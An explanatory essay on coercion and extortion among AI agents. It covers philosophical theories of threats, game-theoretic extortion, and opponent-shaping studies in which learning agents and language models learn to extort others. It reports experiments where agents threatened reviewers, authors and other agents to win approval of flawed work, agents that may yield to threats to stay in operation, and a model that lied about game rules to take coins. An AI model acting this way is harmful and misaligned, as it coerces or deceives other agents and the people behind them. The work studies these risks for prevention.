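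Records don't help an agent that has none. A group could give newcomers the benefit of the doubt, but then a cheat could return under a new name. Tying records to a verified identity would stop this, but it would require more registration and give more power to whoever runs the register.

A group can also try to reform uncooperative members instead of expelling them. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to recommend which members of a network should connect. The system moved uncooperative people into small neighbourhoods where they had an incentive to cooperate, whereas earlier strategies separated them from cooperative people. At the end of the game, people in these networks cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in networks whose connections never changed. The players were people,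 so AI agents might respond differently. Whoever controls such a system could also use it to isolate someone.

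## What counts as coercion

Whoever can isolate an agent can also threaten to do so unless it obeys. If the threat works, the agent gives something up to stay in the group, so a list of members would not reveal the harm.

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying "to get something from another through threats or the use of force". It may benefit only the coercer, or nobody if the coercer has to carry out the threat. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether language-model agents could sway one another. They define coercion as changing the incentives attached to another agent's options "by threatening and imposing costs", so that the agent changes its behaviour to avoid them.

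The definitions differ on whether they include force. An agent that breaks into another firm's database and copies the data gets what it wants without the other firm deciding anything. This is arguably force, so it fits the 2020 definition, but Smith and colleagues study only influence that works through the target's decisions. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the first kind physical coercion and the second volitional coercion.

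They also differ on whether coercion has to succeed. An "effort" can fail, while Smith and colleagues describe a target that gives in. According to Kiener, most philosophers think coercion has to succeed and would call a failed threat attempted coercion. For AI agents, it makes sense to count attempts as well as successes, because a threat that one target ignores may work on the next.

### Persuasion, deception, hard bargaining and exploitation

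In the earlier example, a dataset costs a seller 20 to prepare and is worth 80 to a firm, which could get 15 by using its own staff instead. Suppose the seller's agent wants to raise the price from 40 to 60. It could try any of the following.

| What the seller's agent does | What this changes | Firm's payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the data has a use the firm overlooked (persuasion) | The firm's reasons for buying | 15 |
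| Invents a rival buyer who will pay 60 (deception) | The firm's beliefs, by a falsehood | 15 |
| Says that 60 is its final price (hard bargaining) | The terms available | 15 |
| Says it will lock the firm's records, a loss of 40 (coercion) | The cost of refusing | −25 |

Only the last tactic leaves the firm worse off than its outside option. The tactics can overlap. For example, an agent that threatens to lock records it cannot access uses both deception and coercion.

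Exploitation concerns how the parties divide the gains. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes it as using someone for another's material advantage, with or without coercion or deception. Suppose the firm's staff have left, so its outside option is 0, and the seller charges 78. The firm gains 2 and the seller gains 58. The firm may agree knowing all the facts and still have reason to call the price unfair. One standard of fairness is the price in an ideal market, while another gives the larger share to whichever party is worse off. The seller might be exploiting the firm by either standard. But a lopsided split is extortion only if coercion produced it, and the seller has not threatened the firm.

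### Nozick's account of threats

Most philosophical work on coercion since 1969 builds on an essay of that year by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's conditions. One party coerces another if and only if:

1. The coercer aims to keep the target from doing something.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to the target.
3. The claim is that if the target does it, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable than not doing it.
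4. The target finds the claim credible.
5. The target does not do it.
6. Part of the target's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The conditions also cover making someone act, since forcing a person to hand over money is the same as preventing them from keeping it.

The third condition needs more detail, because ordinary offers have the same form as threats. A robber will harm you unless you pay, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you pay. The words "your money or your life" could even come from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual way to separate threats from offers has four steps:

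- A conditional proposal says what the proposer will do if the target complies and what it will do if the target refuses.
- Of these two responses, take the one the target likes less. For the robber's victim it is the injury, and for the traveller it is getting no holiday.
- Compare the target's situation under that response with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise stand. If the target is worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. If not, it is an offer.
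- Only threats coerce. The robber's victim could previously have kept both money and life and now can't, while the travel agent has taken nothing away.

Some proposals combine a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. They count as threats, because refusing leaves the target below the baseline.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but we can expect something either because it usually happens or because it ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the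 one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

This gives the right answer for the slave, but it is hard to see why the target's preferences should decide what counts as coercion. Michael Gorr argued that if those preferences count when the two baselines differ, they should also count when the baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who don't pay would then be coercing them.

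The standard of what usually happens is also unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off, but has only made them a poorer offer. Nozick's rule seems to give the wrong answer here, since the customers would prefer the old price as the baseline. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's involvement. By this test, the merchant's higher price is an offer because there would be no sale without the merchant, and the slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beating without the owner.

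### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) defends a moral baseline. In its two-part test, the proposer must threaten to leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights, and the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates the second part with a threat to trample someone's flowers unless they kill a person. The threat is wrong, but it doesn't entitle them to kill, whereas a threat to cut off their arm might entitle them to damage a car.

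The moral baseline matches many ordinary judgements. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" seems not to be, although both threaten the same loss. The moral baseline also helps explain why a coerced agreement isn't binding, since the pressure behind it was wrongful.

One objection to the view that coercion must involve a threat to do something wrong is that some coercion seems legitimate. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop the weapon or be shot appears to be coercing him, and rightly. On this view, the officer's threat wouldn't count as coercion.

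Another objection is that the moral baseline gets the explanation backwards. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman writes that the intuitive objection to coercion is that it undermines freedom. If so, we should be able to identify coercion first and then use it to explain why an act is wrong. We can't do that if we must know the act is wrong before we can call it coercion.

Blackmail is a further difficulty for Wertheimer's test. Suppose someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a medical trial. Reporting a crime is permissible and leaves the criminal no worse off than he ought to be, so the threat does not meet the first part of the test. Some defenders of moral accounts reply that threatening a permissible act is illegitimate when the demand is unrelated to the act. That seems right, but it requires a further judgement about which demands are related to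 which acts.

These objections are good reasons to keep the moral question separate. An observer can first ask how much worse off the target would be after refusing than if the proposer had not been involved, and then whether the proposer had a right to impose that loss. The police officer's order is then both coercive and justified. The blackmail case shows that the first question alone doesn't settle whether the pressure was proper.

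### Four hard cases

The table applies the three baselines to four proposals.

| Proposal | What usually happens | Without the proposer | What the target has a right to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier will stop selling unless the buyer pays more | Threat | Offer | Offer, unless a contract guarantees supply |
| A rescuer will help only for a fortune | Offer, unless people usually rescue for free | Offer | Threat, if there is a duty to rescue |
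| A group will fine an agent that breaks its rule | Threat, unless such fines are routine | Threat | No threat, if the rule and fine are fair |
| A marketplace will lock out a seller that won't hand over its data | Threat | Depends on what the seller gave up to join | Threat, if the seller has a right to stay |

**Refusing further trade.** Suppose the data seller has charged 40 every month and now wants 60. Without a deal, the firm's payoff falls from its usual 40 to 15, which is what it would have without the seller. This is therefore hard bargaining, unless the seller has promised to keep the old price. Nozick gives a harder case, in which a drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer that there will be no more sales unless the customer assaults someone. Nobody has a right to buy illegal drugs, so on a moral baseline this is an offer. But the addict prefers the usual course of events,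 in which the dealer sells, so by Nozick's rule it is a threat. The result on the subtraction baseline depends on how much of the dealer's involvement we subtract, because if the dealer caused the addiction, the customer would have been much better off had they never met.

*Locke and Hobhouse on coercion* (Bruenig, 2014) quotes the political theorist L. T. Hobhouse on a person slipping over a precipice who promises his whole fortune for a rope. Hobhouse denied that this is "true consent", because consent is fully free only when the two sides are equal. But the rescuer did not create the danger, and without the rescuer the person would fall anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* show a difficulty with the moral baseline: if a drowning person has no right to an easy and riskless rescue, then demanding an exorbitant price for it is neither a threat nor coercion.

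Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce if it left someone no choice but to accept or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whoever caused the predicament. On his view, a rescuer who demands a high price to save someone from a precipice could be coercing them. Calling this exploitation seems better, because the remedy is different. A ban on threats wouldn't help the person on the precipice, but a duty to rescue or a limit on the price would.

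Suppose an agent can gain 5 by taking more than its quota from a fishery, and the group warns that it will fine the agent 8 for doing so. Breaking the rule would now leave the agent 3 worse off, so it keeps to its quota. On Wertheimer's view, this isn't coercion if the rule and the fine are fair. But then two observers who disagreed about whether the quota was fair would also disagree about whether coercion had occurred, even if they had read the same messages. It is simpler to call the fine coercive and argue separately about whether it is legitimate punishment.

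The factual baseline has the same problem here as with the slave's daily beating, because it would make coercion harder to recognise the more common it became. If the group fines every offender, the fine becomes part of what usually happens, and the warning no longer looks like a threat. By the same test, the demands of a protection racket that has collected money every week for years would not look like threats either.

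London and Heidari point out that as more transactions move online, some services become gateways that people can hardly do without. The firms that control these services can threaten to lock users out unless they make concessions, such as giving up personal data. Exclusion is itself the threat, so the firm need not damage anything the user owns.

Suppose a seller's agent earns 100 a week through a marketplace and could earn 20 elsewhere. The marketplace threatens to exclude the seller unless it hands over customer data worth 50 a week to the seller. The seller complies because that leaves it with 50 instead of 20. The threat works because the seller depends on the marketplace, which could demand anything worth up to 80, the gap between what the seller earns there and what it could earn elsewhere. If the seller could earn 60 elsewhere, the gap would be 40 and it would refuse to hand over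 the data.

Whether this is coercion depends partly on how the seller came to depend on the marketplace. If the seller used to earn 60 from its own website and closed it to join, it would still have 60 without the marketplace, and both refusing and complying leave it worse off than that. If it never had an alternative worth more than 20, complying leaves it 30 better off than it would have been without the marketplace, and the demand looks more like exploitation.

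Zimmerman described a similar case in which an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island. The offer is ordinary if the employer found the person there, but coercive if the employer has been preventing people from building boats to leave. A marketplace that forbids its sellers to trade elsewhere resembles the second employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the coercion in such cases may lie in blocking the exit rather than in the offer. This distinction is useful for designing remedies, because a rule against exclusive contracts would weaken the lock-out threat even if nobody could detect the threat.

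Joan McGregor's account defines coercion in terms of power rather than a baseline. A stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker one depends on it, for example because there is nobody else to deal with, and if the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers serious harm. It coerces if it takes advantage of that position. On this view, the marketplace might be coercing even the seller that never had an alternative, provided that losing its income is serious enough. The account is therefore useful for identifying abuses of dependence, but it also counts some very hard bargains as coercion.

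The rules of the arrangement can also determine whether a demand counts as a threat. If they entitle the seller to stay, a demand that the seller pay extra or be removed is a threat relative to the moral baseline, even if the seller would have had nothing without the marketplace.

### Coercing an AI agent

All these tests assume that the target can become worse off, but an AI agent may have no welfare. Smith and colleagues leave that question open and point instead to an agent's "functional dependencies". Another agent can interfere with its tasks, the tools it needs and its measures of performance. For example, a booking agent that loses access to its user's calendar can no longer do its job, whether or not it has welfare.

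Some theories of coercion apply to AI agents better than others. Feinberg measured coercion largely by how much pressure the target feels. This gives odd results even for people, since someone terrified of being patted on the back could be coerced by the prospect of a pat, and it may give no result for a program without feelings. Nozick's conditions require only that the target rank outcomes, believe the threat and act on it. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) focuses instead on the coercer, who must have the power to enforce a decision about what the target does. Neither account obviously requires a target with feelings. Wertheimer's account often relies on rights, which an AI agent may not have. The agent's principal does have rights, so the moral complaint will often belong to the principal even when the threat is aimed at the agent.

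The experiments by Smith and colleagues include harms to three different parties. An agent that wanted a reviewing agent to approve a flawed scientific report could file delay reports against the reviewer, and enough of these would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role. It could also report the study's lead author, an early-career scientist whose tenure depended on the publication, to the research consortium. In a negotiation over meeting times, one agent could put a permanent negative review on the professional record of the other agent's principal. It could also report the other agent for misconduct, which might get that agent suspended or deregistered.

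Suspension and deregistration are forms of exclusion, and here too the force of a threat depends on what the target would lose. If the principal can start an identical agent a minute later, it loses very little from deregistration. But if the agent's credentials and good record disappear with it, the principal may lose months of accumulated trust. An agent might also give in to a threat even when its principal would lose nothing, because it treats staying in operation as part of its task.

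Threats between agents may look like ordinary office procedure. Smith and colleagues asked six people with relevant experience, including product managers and heads of operations, whether their privacy-review scenario was realistic. The six thought it unrealistic for one agent to revoke another's access to tools, because organisations keep such permissions separate. They suggested deadlines, complaints to senior managers and attacks on a reviewer's reputation instead. Such acts are often legitimate. An agent that reports a late review may be doing its job, but if it offers to withhold the report in return for approval of unsafe code, that is close to blackmail. Someone reading a log that records only the report could not tell which had happened.

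Nozick's sixth condition, that the threat caused the target to comply, can also be hard to verify. When reviewing agents in these experiments approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason, and they had usually heard other arguments too.

Even a clear case of coercion leaves open whether the threat wrongs its target, reduces the target's blame or invalidates consent. Kiener reports that some theorists use a different standard for each. A threat to file a delay report may wrong a reviewing agent and its principal, yet be too slight to excuse approving code that exposes customers' data. A threat to shut a firm out of its only market might be serious enough to void a contract its agent signed.

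The standard for coercion can also affect how often threats occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lenient standard makes giving in more reasonable, while a strict one may make targets less willing to yield. A coercer has less to gain from threatening a target it expects to refuse.

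## How threats and extortion work in games

Whether a target gives in to a threat depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose an agent demands 30 from a firm and threatens to delete records that are worth 100 to the firm. The firm thinks there is a one-in-two chance that the agent would really do it. Refusing has an expected cost of 100 × ½ = 50, while paying costs 30, so the firm pays. A target that cares only about its expected payoff gives in when

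demand < harm × chance that the threatener carries out the threat.

With these numbers, the firm pays if it thinks the chance is above 30%.

This assumes that the records are safe once the firm pays. If the firm thinks there is a 25% chance of losing them anyway, paying has an expected cost of 30 + 25 = 55, and refusing is cheaper. The agent therefore needs the firm to believe both its threat and its promise to stop, which is why credible promises help ransomware attackers.

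### Why credibility is difficult

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) points out that carrying out a threat also hurts the threatener, because doing harm takes resources and may bring retaliation or legal action. Suppose the agent would lose 20 by deleting the records. Once the firm has refused, deleting them won't bring in the 30, so an agent that considers only its payoff from then on does nothing. A firm that works this out puts the chance of deletion at zero and refuses.

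The agent can make the threat credible if it has a reputation to protect. Suppose it has another target next month, which will pay 30 if the agent punishes the first refusal and nothing otherwise. If the agent values a payoff next month at γ times the same payoff today, punishing is worthwhile when 30γ ≥ 20, or γ ≥ ⅔. An agent that threatens many targets therefore has more reason to carry out its threats than one that will never threaten anyone again.

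Commitment can also make a threat credible. If the agent has visibly bound itself to delete the records after any refusal, the firm must choose between losing 30 by paying and losing 100 by refusing. The agent gains 30 from each target that pays and loses 20 on each that refuses, so it profits on average if more than 40% of its targets pay. It has no reason to threaten a target that it knows will never pay, which is the idea behind policies of refusing threats.

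The agent can reduce its risk further by committing to only a chance of carrying out its threat, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. A 35% chance of deletion is enough to make the firm pay, since its expected loss of 35 is more than the 30 demanded. It also cuts the agent's expected loss after a refusal from 20 to 7, so the agent breaks even if only 19% of its targets pay.

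If both sides judge the situation correctly, the agent never has to carry out a threat that works. But the firm may doubt a commitment that is real. If it sees only a 20% chance that the agent is committed, it refuses and loses 100, and the agent loses 20. Both would have preferred the firm to pay. The agent can't easily correct the mistake by insisting that it means what it says, because a bluffing agent would say the same. Clifton draws here on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational states can end up at war because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

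### Bargaining with threats

A threat can also change the terms of a bargain without any specific demand. John Nash showed how in 1953 with a theory of bargaining in which the two sides choose their own disagreement point, the outcome they get if they fail to agree.

Nash's earlier solution (1950) took the disagreement point as given and chose the division that maximised the product of the two sides' gains over it. When the sides can transfer payoff freely, for example as money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains of the total. If agents A and B are dividing 10 and both get nothing when talks fail, each gets 5.

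Now suppose A can commit to carrying out a threat if talks fail, and that doing so would cost A 1 and B 4. The disagreement point becomes −1 for A and −4 for B. An agreement is now worth 10 − (−5) = 15 more than disagreement, so each side gains 7.5. A gets −1 + 7.5 = 6.5 and B gets −4 + 7.5 = 3.5. The two agents still divide the full 10, and A never carries out the threat.

In general, if the disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, A gets (10 + d_A − d_B)/2. Only the difference between d_A and d_B matters, so a threat helps the agent making it if carrying it out would hurt the other agent more. A threat to lower both disagreement payoffs by 4 would leave the split at 5 each.

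In Nash's full theory, both sides choose threats before they bargain. Suppose B can commit to an act that would lower B's payoff by 2 and A's by 3.

| Threats | Disagreement payoffs (A, B) | Gain from agreeing | Division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 10 | 5, 5 |
| A only | −1, −4 | 15 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| A and B | −4, −6 | 20 | 6, 4 |

B recovers half a point by making a threat of its own. Each threat is a sensible choice for the agent that makes it, but the two agents would now lose 10 points in total if talks broke down, compared with 5 when only A made a threat and nothing when neither did.

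The theory assumes that A can commit to its threat. Once talks have failed, A would get −1 by performing the threatened act and 0 by not performing it, so it would not perform the act unless it had bound itself to do so. If B knows that A is free to change its mind, the split goes back to 5 each.

The theory also assumes that the two sides still bargain after making their threats. In the earlier data-seller example, the threat to lock the firm's records lowered the firm's disagreement payoff from 15 to −25 and cost the seller nothing. Under Nash's solution, this would raise the price from 42.5 to 62.5. The seller instead got 90 because it committed to the price as well as the punishment, which left the firm nothing to bargain over.

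### Extortion in a repeated game

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can extort another without stating a demand or a threat. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. This is extortion when the relationship favours the player who enforces it.

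In the game of the two delivery firms, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A player's surplus is the amount by which its payoff exceeds 1. Suppose A wants its average surplus to be three times B's. After each round, A calculates a gap, its own surplus minus three times B's. If A cooperated in that round, it cooperates in the next one with probability 1 + gap/26. If A defected, it cooperates with probability gap/26.

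| Last round | A's surplus | B's surplus | Gap | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| A cooperated, B defected | −1 | 4 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 4 | −1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson used determinants from matrix algebra to prove that this works, so these are known as zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof. Under A's rule, its probability of cooperating changes from each round to the next by the expected gap divided by 26. Over N rounds, these changes add up to the difference between A's last probability and its first, which can't be larger than 1 because both lie between 0 and 1. The average change is therefore at most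 1/N, which shrinks to zero as the game goes on, and so does the average gap. A zero average gap means that A's average surplus is three times B's. The proof makes no assumption about how B plays.

The number 26 isn't special. Dividing the gap by any number from 13 upwards gives valid probabilities and the same ratio.

B can't change the ratio, but it can change the size of both surpluses.

| How B plays | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
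|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. A then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 and B averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. B cannot average more than this against A's strategy, so if B adjusts its behaviour to improve its own payoff, it ends up always cooperating while A keeps defecting in more than a third of the rounds.

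Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 3 per round that each player could earn by cooperating, A is using the harm its defections do to B to take a larger share. If the baseline is endless mutual defection, B is 0.91 better off, and A looks more like a hard bargainer. B's outside option also limits what A can take. If B could earn 2 per round by dealing with someone else, it would leave unless A reduced its factor from 3 to 8/3 or less.

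B also has a counter-threat, which is to defect until A changes its strategy. B would lose 0.91 per round by doing this, and A would lose 2.73. By Nash's reasoning, a threat that hurts A three times as much as B should be strong. But it works only if A is willing to change and B is willing to wait, so extortion favours whichever player is more stubborn. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that a victim could in principle overcome extortion if it understood that its opponent can change strategy too.

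### Why extortion rarely spreads

Hilbe and colleagues tested whether extortion would take over in evolutionary models where players tend to copy strategies that earn more. In a single population, extortion tends to defeat itself because extortioners meet one another more often as it spreads. When two of them meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero.

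Win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, also outperforms extortion in direct competition if the population is larger than 1 plus the extortion factor (larger than four for a factor of 3). When Hilbe and colleagues let players adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer. In such a small group, earning more than one's rivals is an advantage even if everyone earns little.

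However, extortion can help cooperation get started. Extortioners earn as much as unconditional defectors when the two meet, so they can spread by chance in a population of defectors. Once defectors are rare, players using the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy can replace the extortioners and establish cooperation.

The result is different when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a host species and the symbionts that live in it. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to whatever their hosts did, and the hosts evolved to extort them. With the settings they chose, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. To keep extorting, hosts also have to resist defecting all the time, which brings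 them even more once their partners always cooperate. A large platform that rarely changes its agent's strategy, while its customers' agents adapt every day, would resemble the slow host.

Extortion also does badly in tournaments, where a strategy needs a high total score. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament with 204 strategies. Three extortion strategies won about 86% of their matches but ranked 200th to 202nd, with about 1.8 points per round, because both players defected most of the time. The two highest-scoring strategies earned 2.94 points per round but won fewer than a quarter of their matches.

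Those top strategies cooperated with one another but behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker ones. They could tell opponents apart because they remembered more than one round. Selective extortion is more worrying than indiscriminate extortion because a population could look cooperative on average while its weakest members were exploited.

People may also be easier to extort when they know they are playing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human participants played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the participants knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

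### Learning agents that discover extortion

Press and Dyson worked out extortion mathematically, but AI agents can also discover it by trial and error, by learning how another agent learns. A naive learner adjusts its strategy to do better against its opponent's current behaviour, which it treats as fixed. An agent that anticipates these adjustments can steer them, which researchers call opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), calculates how the opponent will update and takes this into account. It requires the opponent's learning rule and predicts only a step or so ahead.

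Lu and colleagues removed these limits by treating a whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updates its strategy, and the shaper chooses its own strategy for the next game. The shaper's goal is to maximise its total reward over 100 such updates, with no explicit aim of extorting the opponent.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The shaper averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The shaper began by playing tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, until the learner cooperated. It then switched between defecting and a strategy resembling extortion.

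The learner scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Press and Dyson's strategies can't push a victim that low if it responds optimally, so the shaper was also benefiting from how slowly the learner adapted. To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained the shaper against an opponent that could see the shaper's next strategy and compute the best reply. The shaper still averaged −0.71, and the payoffs lay close to the straight line that extortion produces. Lu and colleagues believe this was the first time a learning algorithm had discovered zero-determinant extortion.

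Later work needed less information about the victim. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, the shaper, that saw only its own payoffs and the moves in the game. By the end of the game, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. When the shaper instead played its final strategy unchanged from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the learner's earlier cooperation came from the way the shaper changed its behaviour over time.

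Language models can shape one another too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters, to play the game by choosing a single letter each round. One copy updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated several times, and it received a running count of past outcomes.

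| Study | Mutual cooperation pays | Mutual defection pays | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | −1 | −2 | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Lee and colleagues (implied by the final cooperation rates) | 3 | 1 | about 4.4 | about 0.6 |

In all three studies, the naive learner ended up with less than it would have got from mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, which could not send messages and kept training on its opponent's moves throughout. This exact attack would not work on a language-model agent whose developer does not retrain it on its dealings with others.

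Shaping can also help the agent being shaped. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but each may settle for a hare because that is safer. Two naive language models in Garcia Segura and colleagues' study averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), a shaper averaged 22.4 and its partner 21.5 in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while two naive learners got 5.6 each. Whether a shaper extorts its partner or leads it to a better outcome for both depends on which gives the shaper a higher reward.

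### How two extortioners can learn to cooperate

Two extortioners with fixed strategies each get a surplus of zero. But if both keep learning, each faces a partner whose strategy makes cooperation worthwhile, and this can lead them out of defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) first trained agents against naive learners, which the agents learned to extort. When the researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative.

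Whether agents learn to cooperate can depend on the opponents they train against. A group made up only of agents that take others' learning into account stayed in mutual defection, because none of them ever saw how its behaviour could change a learner's. In a mixed group, agents learned not to defect all the time by playing against naive learners, and not to extort by playing against one another. This also explains a 2022 result, in which Lu and colleagues trained shapers against naive learners at first and then gradually replaced the learners with other shapers. The shapers averaged −1.01 each, almost exactly the reward for full cooperation.

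Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same sequence without separate naive learners. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, to play 100-round games. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. To do well against so many strategies, the agents learned to work out what each opponent was doing and adapt to it within a single game.

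This ability made them vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to push it into unfair cooperation. Two such extortioners then learned to cooperate when they trained together. The frozen agent's network never changed, so an agent can be extorted even after its developer stops training it, as long as it adapts to what it sees. Large language models also adapt in this way, but Weis and colleagues tested only small networks trained on this one game.

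The cooperation was also fragile. The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game whom they were facing, or trained them only against other learners.

Extortion led to cooperation only between agents with similar abilities, so it can still do harm. In Lee and colleagues' study, copies of the shaper cooperated with one another in 99.8% of the final rounds, but the same shaper exploited the naive learner. A developer that tested an agent only against its own copies would miss the exploitation.

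Some training methods produce agents that are harder to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two language models exchange messages and then divide coins over several rounds. In each round, the agents privately drew hands of rock, paper or scissors, which determined who valued each coin at 10 and who valued it at 1. Both earned the most over time if they told the truth and gave the coins to whoever valued them more.

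Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model tested greedy. A small model trained this way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to take advantage of its opponent. In some games, the small model told the larger one that scissors beat rock and claimed the coins on that basis. This is deception under the distinctions used earlier, since the small model made no threat.

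Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent's training take account of how its partner is doing. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Agent | Paired with its own kind | Paired with a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the total for both | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

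The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some cooperation in return for much better protection. A new agent trained to do as well as possible against one of them learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment agents also took somewhat more than their share from partners that always cooperated. The method was unreliable, since two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents. It also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which competing firms may not be willing to share.

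### Commitment races

An extortioner benefits from being stubborn, as does anyone who can commit to carrying out a threat. If both sides know this, each has a reason to commit first. Clifton discusses the resulting danger as "commitment races", an idea he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo.

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, A and B, head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton gives these payoffs, with A's first.

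| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A visibly throws out its steering wheel, B can only choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, so B swerves and A gets 1. B could have done the same to A, so whoever commits first gets the 1. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Suppose A must decide whether to commit without knowing whether B already has. Let q be the probability that B has committed, and assume B will swerve if it hasn't. Committing gives A an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 10q and swerving gives it −q, so committing is better whenever q is below 10%. A could wait to find out what B has done, but B could commit in the meantime. Each agent therefore wants to act early, when it knows least about the other.

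The same thing can happen in bargaining. Suppose that, in the example of dividing 10, A binds itself to perform its harmful act unless it gets 8, while B binds itself to accept nothing less than 5. Either commitment might have succeeded alone, but together they require 13, and only 10 is available. A carries out its threat, leaving A with −1 and B with −4, although both would have preferred an equal split.

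Transparency could make a race to commit better or worse. Clifton notes that a country that monitors its rival closely may detect a doomsday device before it is finished, which makes it less likely that both sides commit at once and clash by accident. But transparency also makes commitments more useful for coercion, because there is less point in throwing out your steering wheel in a game of chicken if the other driver can't see you do it.

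Learning agents have already crashed in this way. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Chicken in which a crash costs each player 100. LOLA agents learned to drive on almost immediately, which worked against most opponents, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, so they crashed most of the time.

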